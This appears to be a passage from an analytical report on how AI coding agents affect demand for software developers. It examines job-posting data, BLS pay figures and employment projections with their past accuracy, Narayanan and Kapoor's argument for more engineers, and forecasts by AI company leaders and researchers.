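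Many engineers at AI companies design experiments or build the systems that train AI models, and few people have the skills for this work. A computer programmer who maintains payroll software at a bank would have trouble moving into one of these jobs. When an AI company recruits an experienced engineer, it may leave another employer with a vacancy or a smaller team. Block's plans suggest a similar shift inside an ordinary company, since Ahuja expected it to keep hiring AI-focused engineers after dismissing nearly half its staff.

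A drop in the number of engineers at AI companies would be more informative than the growth so far. Demand is rising so quickly that these companies would probably employ fewer engineers only if AI had taken over much of the work of designing and checking software as well as writing it.

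## Forecasts of demand for programmers

US employers advertise somewhat more software jobs than they did in early 2025, but far fewer than in 2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment to grow slowly for software developers and decline for computer programmers. Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic about software engineers, while some leaders of AI companies expect heavy job losses among junior office workers.

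### Job advertisements since the 2022 peak

The job site Indeed tracks US software development job postings with an index set to 100 for February 2020. Postings more than doubled during the pandemic hiring boom and peaked in 2022. The index had fallen to 66 by February 7, 2025, and had risen to 72 by May 1, 2026, according to FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*.

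Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reports that software postings rose almost 15 percent between the launch of Claude Code in late February 2025 and June 2026, while postings for all jobs fell 7 percent. It says the timing "cannot be ignored". But this starting date makes the recovery look larger. The figures imply that the index of software postings was about 63 at the launch, lower than on February 7, and counting from February 7 would show a rise of only about 10 percent. Claude Code also started as a limited preview, which can hardly have changed many companies' hiring plans that spring. In Germany and France, where companies can buy the same tools, software's share of postings did not rise.

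In June 2026, software job postings were still 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level, while postings for all jobs had returned to theirs. Poleg's *Software development job postings vs. all jobs*, with data to mid-August, still finds software much weaker than the overall market. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) repeated the 15 percent figure in October, but that figure covers the rise to June, not a further rise in the autumn.

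### Who the advertisements are for

Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) sorts postings by the responsibilities and training they involve. Entry-level jobs typically need up to a year of experience, mid-level jobs two to four years and senior jobs at least five.

| Share of US postings, early to mid-2026 | Entry | Mid-level | Senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 4.5% | 26.2% | 69.3% |
| All jobs | 46% | 40% | 14% |

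Entry-level jobs made up a small share of technology postings even before coding assistants arrived. Between 2019 and 2025 that share fell by a little over one percentage point, while the mid-level share fell by 7.7 points and the senior share rose by 9. Because the entry-level share was so small to begin with, the one-point fall could mean that it shrank by about a fifth.

Senior roles made up 71 percent of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026, according to Indeed, which takes this as a sign that the recovery is not broad. But senior roles already made up about 69 percent of software postings, so they grew at roughly the same rate as the rest. Entry-level postings may still have fallen, because the remaining 29 percent of the increase combines them with mid-level postings. Jobs with AI in the title, some of them senior, accounted for 37 percent of the increase,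 which is a better sign that demand has changed.

Requirements had tightened before coding agents were in wide use. Indeed Hiring Lab's *Experience requirements have tightened amid the tech hiring freeze* (2025) found that in early 2025 postings for senior and manager titles were 19 percent below their pre-pandemic level, compared with 34 percent for standard and junior titles. The share of tech postings that asked for at least five years' experience rose from 37 percent in the second quarter of 2022 to 42 percent three years later. A fall in the share asking for two to four years offset this increase, so the market is harder for early-career developers as well as new graduates.

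### What postings can mislead about

Job postings can fall while employment rises. In the government's household survey, the number of people working full time in computing rose by 27 percent between 2019 and 2025, but software postings ended that period about a third below their pre-pandemic level.

One reason is that companies advertise mainly to replace people who leave. If a company keeps 100 developers and ten leave one year but only five leave the next because they are nervous about the job market, its postings halve while its employment stays the same. Postings track hiring more closely than employment, but postings and hiring can still change by different amounts. In Raymond and Dillon's Copilot study, advertisements fell by nearly twice as much as hiring.

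Employers also fill jobs without advertising them on Indeed. A large company may recruit fifty graduates through internships and university visits with one advertisement or none, while advertising each senior post separately. The 4.5 percent figure therefore probably understates the entry-level share of hiring. This undercounting would explain a fall in the figure only if companies had also changed how they recruit.

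### Developers' pay

Pay data provide a check on the job postings, since employers competing for scarce developers should have to offer more. The table compares median pay in two editions of the Bureau of Labor Statistics guide. The earlier edition combines developers with testers.

| Median annual pay | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers and testers | $131,450 | $134,040 | +2.0% |
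| Computer programmers | $98,670 | $100,390 | +1.7% |
| All computer occupations | $105,990 | $109,470 | +3.3% |
| All occupations | $49,500 | $50,980 | +3.0% |

Pay for developers and programmers rose slightly less than prices and less than pay in general. The shift towards experienced staff should have raised the median, so pay for the same job may have grown less than the table shows. Advertised pay grew no faster, with pay in software postings 2.1 percent higher in December 2025 than a year earlier (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026). These figures do not suggest a general shortage of developers, though employers may still be competing hard for a few specialities.

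### The official projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes ten-year projections every year. It has cut its expected growth for software developers twice in a row.

| Period | Developers at start | Developers at end | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–33 | 1,692,100 | 1,995,700 | 17.9% |
| 2024–34 | 1,693,800 | 1,961,400 | 15.8% |
| 2025–35 | 1,717,800 | 1,892,600 | 10.2% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics now expects about 103,000 fewer developers in 2035 than it previously expected for 2033. The new projection implies growth of about 1 percent a year, the same rate that Crane and Soto found for coders after ChatGPT's release. That is still well above the 3.5 percent growth the Bureau expects for all jobs over ten years. Asterisk's *AI Isn't Coming for Tech Jobs—Yet* puts past growth in computing jobs at 2.6 percent a year.

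Expected openings for developers have also fallen, from 115,200 a year to 95,300. The earlier figure is from the 2024–34 edition, as listed in O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*. About 82 percent of the new figure comes from replacing people who leave. For computer programmers, WageDex's *Software Developer Job Outlook*, which reproduces the Bureau's figures, gives a 7.3 percent decline and 4,400 openings a year. The Bureau's previous edition projected a 6 percent decline and 5,500 openings.

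According to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics extends past relationships into the future and assumes that technology will progress at its historical pace. It does not assume that AI will transform the economy within ten years. Its economists research new technologies separately but adjust an occupation's projection only when they find convincing evidence.

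Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, explain how the Bureau applied this to developers in the 2023–33 edition. They judged that AI was well suited to developers' tasks, but that higher productivity could lower software prices and raise demand, and that companies would need developers to build and maintain AI systems. They found no clear evidence that the productivity gains would outweigh the extra demand. In terms of the jobs formula, the Bureau assumed that demand would grow enough to offset the labour saved, but did not estimate an elasticity.

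That reasoning was based on information available in June 2024, before coding agents were in wide use. The later cuts may reflect new judgments about AI, but slower recent growth would also lower a projection based on past trends. The Bureau's count of developers rose by only 25,700, or 1.5 percent, between 2023 and 2025. Its guide gives only reasons for growth, so it does not show which explanation is right.

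Machovec and colleagues acknowledge that their methods are "not designed to capture extremely rapid technological change". The assumption of gradual change would look wrong if the number of developers fell for two or three years outside a recession while companies released more software.

### How past projections turned out

The Bureau has usually predicted correctly whether programming jobs would increase or decrease, but not by how much. The table compares its projections with employment changes in the household survey, using the nearest years in the series given earlier, except in the last row, which uses the Bureau's own evaluation.

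| Occupation and period | Projected | Actual, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers, 2008–18 | −3% | −12% (2007–19) |
| Computer programmers, 2010–20 | +12% | +3% (2011–19) |
| Computer programmers, 2014–24 | −8% | −28% (2015–24) |
| Software developers, 2010–20 | +30% | +73% (2011–19) |
| All computing and mathematical jobs, 2014–24 | +13% | +39% |

The projections come from three Bureau of Labor Statistics publications (*Computer Software Engineers and Computer Programmers*, which is an old edition of its guide, the guide for 2010–20 and the overview for 2014–24) and from Dice's *Expect 270,000 New Software Development Jobs by 2020* (2012).

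The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 363,100 computer programmers in 2010 and projected 406,800 for 2020, a 12 percent rise, but by 2024 it counted only 121,200. Some of that fall may come from reclassification, since the Bureau changed its occupation codes in 2010 and 2018. Reclassification also inflates the growth in developers. Even allowing for it, the projected rise in programmers looks wrong.

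The 39 percent figure follows from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, which reports errors as shares of total employment. Computing jobs made up 2.70 percent of employment in 2014, and the Bureau projected 2.87 percent for 2024. That projection missed by 0.45 percentage points, while a guess of no change would have missed by 0.62. Together, these errors imply an actual share of about 3.3 percent. Since total employment grew by 12.9 percent, computing employment must have grown by about 39 percent.

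Across all occupational groups, the Bureau predicted growth or decline correctly 86 percent of the time. It expected total employment to grow by only 6.5 percent, partly because it assumes a stable economy and does not try to predict recessions or recoveries. Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, concludes that the Bureau has historically underestimated changes in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. The number of data scientists, for example, grew by 553 percent, while the Bureau had projected 23 percent.

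The same caution applies to occupations that technology shrinks. When digital cameras were replacing film, the Bureau projected that the number of photographic process workers would fall 23.6 percent between 2004 and 2014. It fell 67 percent, from 86,300 to 28,800. The Bureau did better with truck drivers, where it ignored predictions about self-driving vehicles. The number of drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023.

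The projected decline in computer programmers is more reliable in direction than in size, and the loss could easily be several times larger than the projected 7.3 percent. The projected 10 percent growth in software developers is less certain. It is too low if demand for software responds as it did in the 2010s, but developer employment may fall if AI agents learn to do most of the job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' past success is little evidence against such a fall, because its method assumes that agents will not become this capable soon.

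### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for more software engineers

Narayanan and Kapoor expect much more software and probably more software engineers. In their June 2026 essay, they identify three limits on software production besides writing code: deciding and specifying what to build, checking and taking responsibility for what the team delivers, and understanding the program and the business well enough to do both.

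They argue that better AI will not remove the need for people to make decisions. Once AI can make a decision well, every competitor can use it, so making that decision well no longer gives a company an advantage. People then work on harder decisions, and there will always be more of these as software becomes more complex. On delivery, they say that AI is too unreliable for a company to release important software that nobody understands, and that even if AI became reliable enough, society could use law, policy and professional norms to keep people accountable. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting.

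They support this with SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. Only 44 percent of agent-written code survived into the developers' saved changes, and changes made with little human supervision introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code written by people alone. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that these volunteers may not be typical. Larger samples show similar problems, though, and Faros AI found that incidents per pull request rose as AI use increased.

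But agents already do some of the deciding and delivering. At the business software firm that He and colleagues studied, people now review a smaller share of pull requests, and AI approves some changes by itself. Tech Times UK reports that AI agents took part in one in three pull requests on GitHub by October 2026, up from fewer than one in ten a year earlier. Many companies let agents change live systems that customers depend on. Agents also settle details that a request leaves open, such as which repairs an insurance manager would count as similar.

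Narayanan and Kapoor say that disasters caused by unsupervised agents attract attention because they are rare. They also say that nobody has good data on how often companies use AI for important work with poor supervision. The He study suggests that companies may withdraw supervision gradually, without any disaster.

Accountability also creates fewer jobs than the essay implies, because answering for a release takes fewer people than understanding every line of it. The comparison with cranes has the same weakness, because a crane needs an operator but replaces many people who would otherwise carry the load. The number of jobs therefore depends on how much building there is.

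More difficult decisions may not need more people. An insurer's managers might spend months deciding whether to let customers settle small claims automatically. That decision could matter more than all the app's screen designs, yet involve only four people.

The forecast therefore holds only if demand for software keeps growing strongly and more software still requires more people who understand it. Strong growth is uncertain if parts of the market are near saturation. Narayanan and Kapoor say AI is a poor substitute for software engineers, which is reasonable for today's agents but disputed for future ones. If companies released more software for several years with fewer engineers and no increase in failures, that would be strong evidence against this view. Block has reported faster product development since cutting its staff, but less than a year of results without failure figures is not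 enough evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor also bet against Khadar's prediction that people who are not engineers will make much of the new software. FORTRAN, COBOL and the database language SQL all raised similar hopes, and they think the barrier was skilled judgment, not learning a language. Spreadsheets are a counterexample, since most people use them without a programmer's help. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that whether to call non-engineers who make software "software engineers" may be partly a question of words. But it matters a great deal to programmers looking for work whether a company hires one of them or has an accountant write the software as part of an existing job.

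They also don't promise that today's engineers will get the new jobs, and they expect large changes in which firms, places and levels of experience benefit. They set aside companies such as Chegg, a homework help service that laid off workers after AI reduced demand for its product. AI did not take over those workers' tasks, but its effect on them resembles that of mobile banking on bank tellers.

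### Forecasts from company leaders

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise US unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. He repeated the warning about entry-level jobs in a January 2026 essay. The forecast covers office workers in general, but junior programmers are among the most exposed.

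Amodei's forecast of a halving in entry-level jobs has not come true so far, and its latest deadline is May 2030. In the payroll records, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations fell by 3 percent in the year to July 2026. It would have to drop by about 15 percent a year from now on to halve within five years of Amodei's interview. The comparison is rough because people of that age are not the only entry-level workers.

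Stable total employment is weak evidence against the forecast, since halving the number of young workers in the most exposed occupations would remove only about 2 percent of all jobs. Employment among older workers has also grown, and AI has created work, for example in building data centres and installing AI systems. But these factors would not hide an unemployment rate of 10 percent, and the country's rate is far below that.

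Amodei's forecast assumes that companies will quickly employ fewer junior workers as AI improves, and that new junior jobs will not appear fast enough to replace the old ones. If AI keeps improving and junior employment in jobs exposed to AI is steady or rising in 2028, at least one of these assumptions will have been wrong.

Earlier predictions with dates were right about the direction but too early. In March 2025 Amodei said AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Claude was writing more than 90 percent of the code at Anthropic by September 2026, and perhaps earlier, but the six months had ended in September 2025. Developers elsewhere were well behind. Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2025 that Meta and other companies would probably have AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer. In November 2026, Epoch AI still found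 no model that could do whole tasks to the standard it sets for its own staff.

Company leaders disagree. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said in August 2025 that replacing junior employees with AI was one of the dumbest things he had heard, because companies would later have no experienced staff. Eric Kutcher, who chairs the consulting firm McKinsey in North America, expects developers who use AI well to benefit from the growing need for software, according to Tech Times UK. All of them lead companies that sell AI or advice about it, so commercial interest does not explain their disagreement. Amodei sees new models before the public does, but that gives him little insight into how fast an insurer will reorganise its software teams.

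Executives may also underestimate the work of building software. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Aaron Levie, who runs the online storage company Box, as arguing that chief executives can quickly build a prototype with AI but do not see the remaining 90 percent of the work needed to turn it into a product.

### A survey of AI researchers

In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 published AI researchers when AI would be able to do various kinds of work. Their combined forecast gave at least a 50 percent chance that AI could build a payment processing website from scratch by 2028, and a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When asked about occupations instead of tasks, they gave a 10 percent chance that all occupations could be fully automated by 2037 and a 50 percent chance by 2116.

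If machines could do every task better than people, they should be able to do every occupation. The 69-year gap between the two answers means that the wording of the question greatly affected them. Respondents may have been thinking of the parts of a job that a list of tasks leaves out, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, or they may have been inconsistent.

Both questions assumed uninterrupted scientific progress and concerned what AI could do, not whether employers would use it. If a software company ran for several years without human developers and kept its customers, that would suggest 2116 is far too late for programmers. The website forecast already looks cautious, since a coding agent can probably build a basic version now. The researchers were also changing their minds quickly, as a similar survey a year earlier had put the date for every task at 2060.
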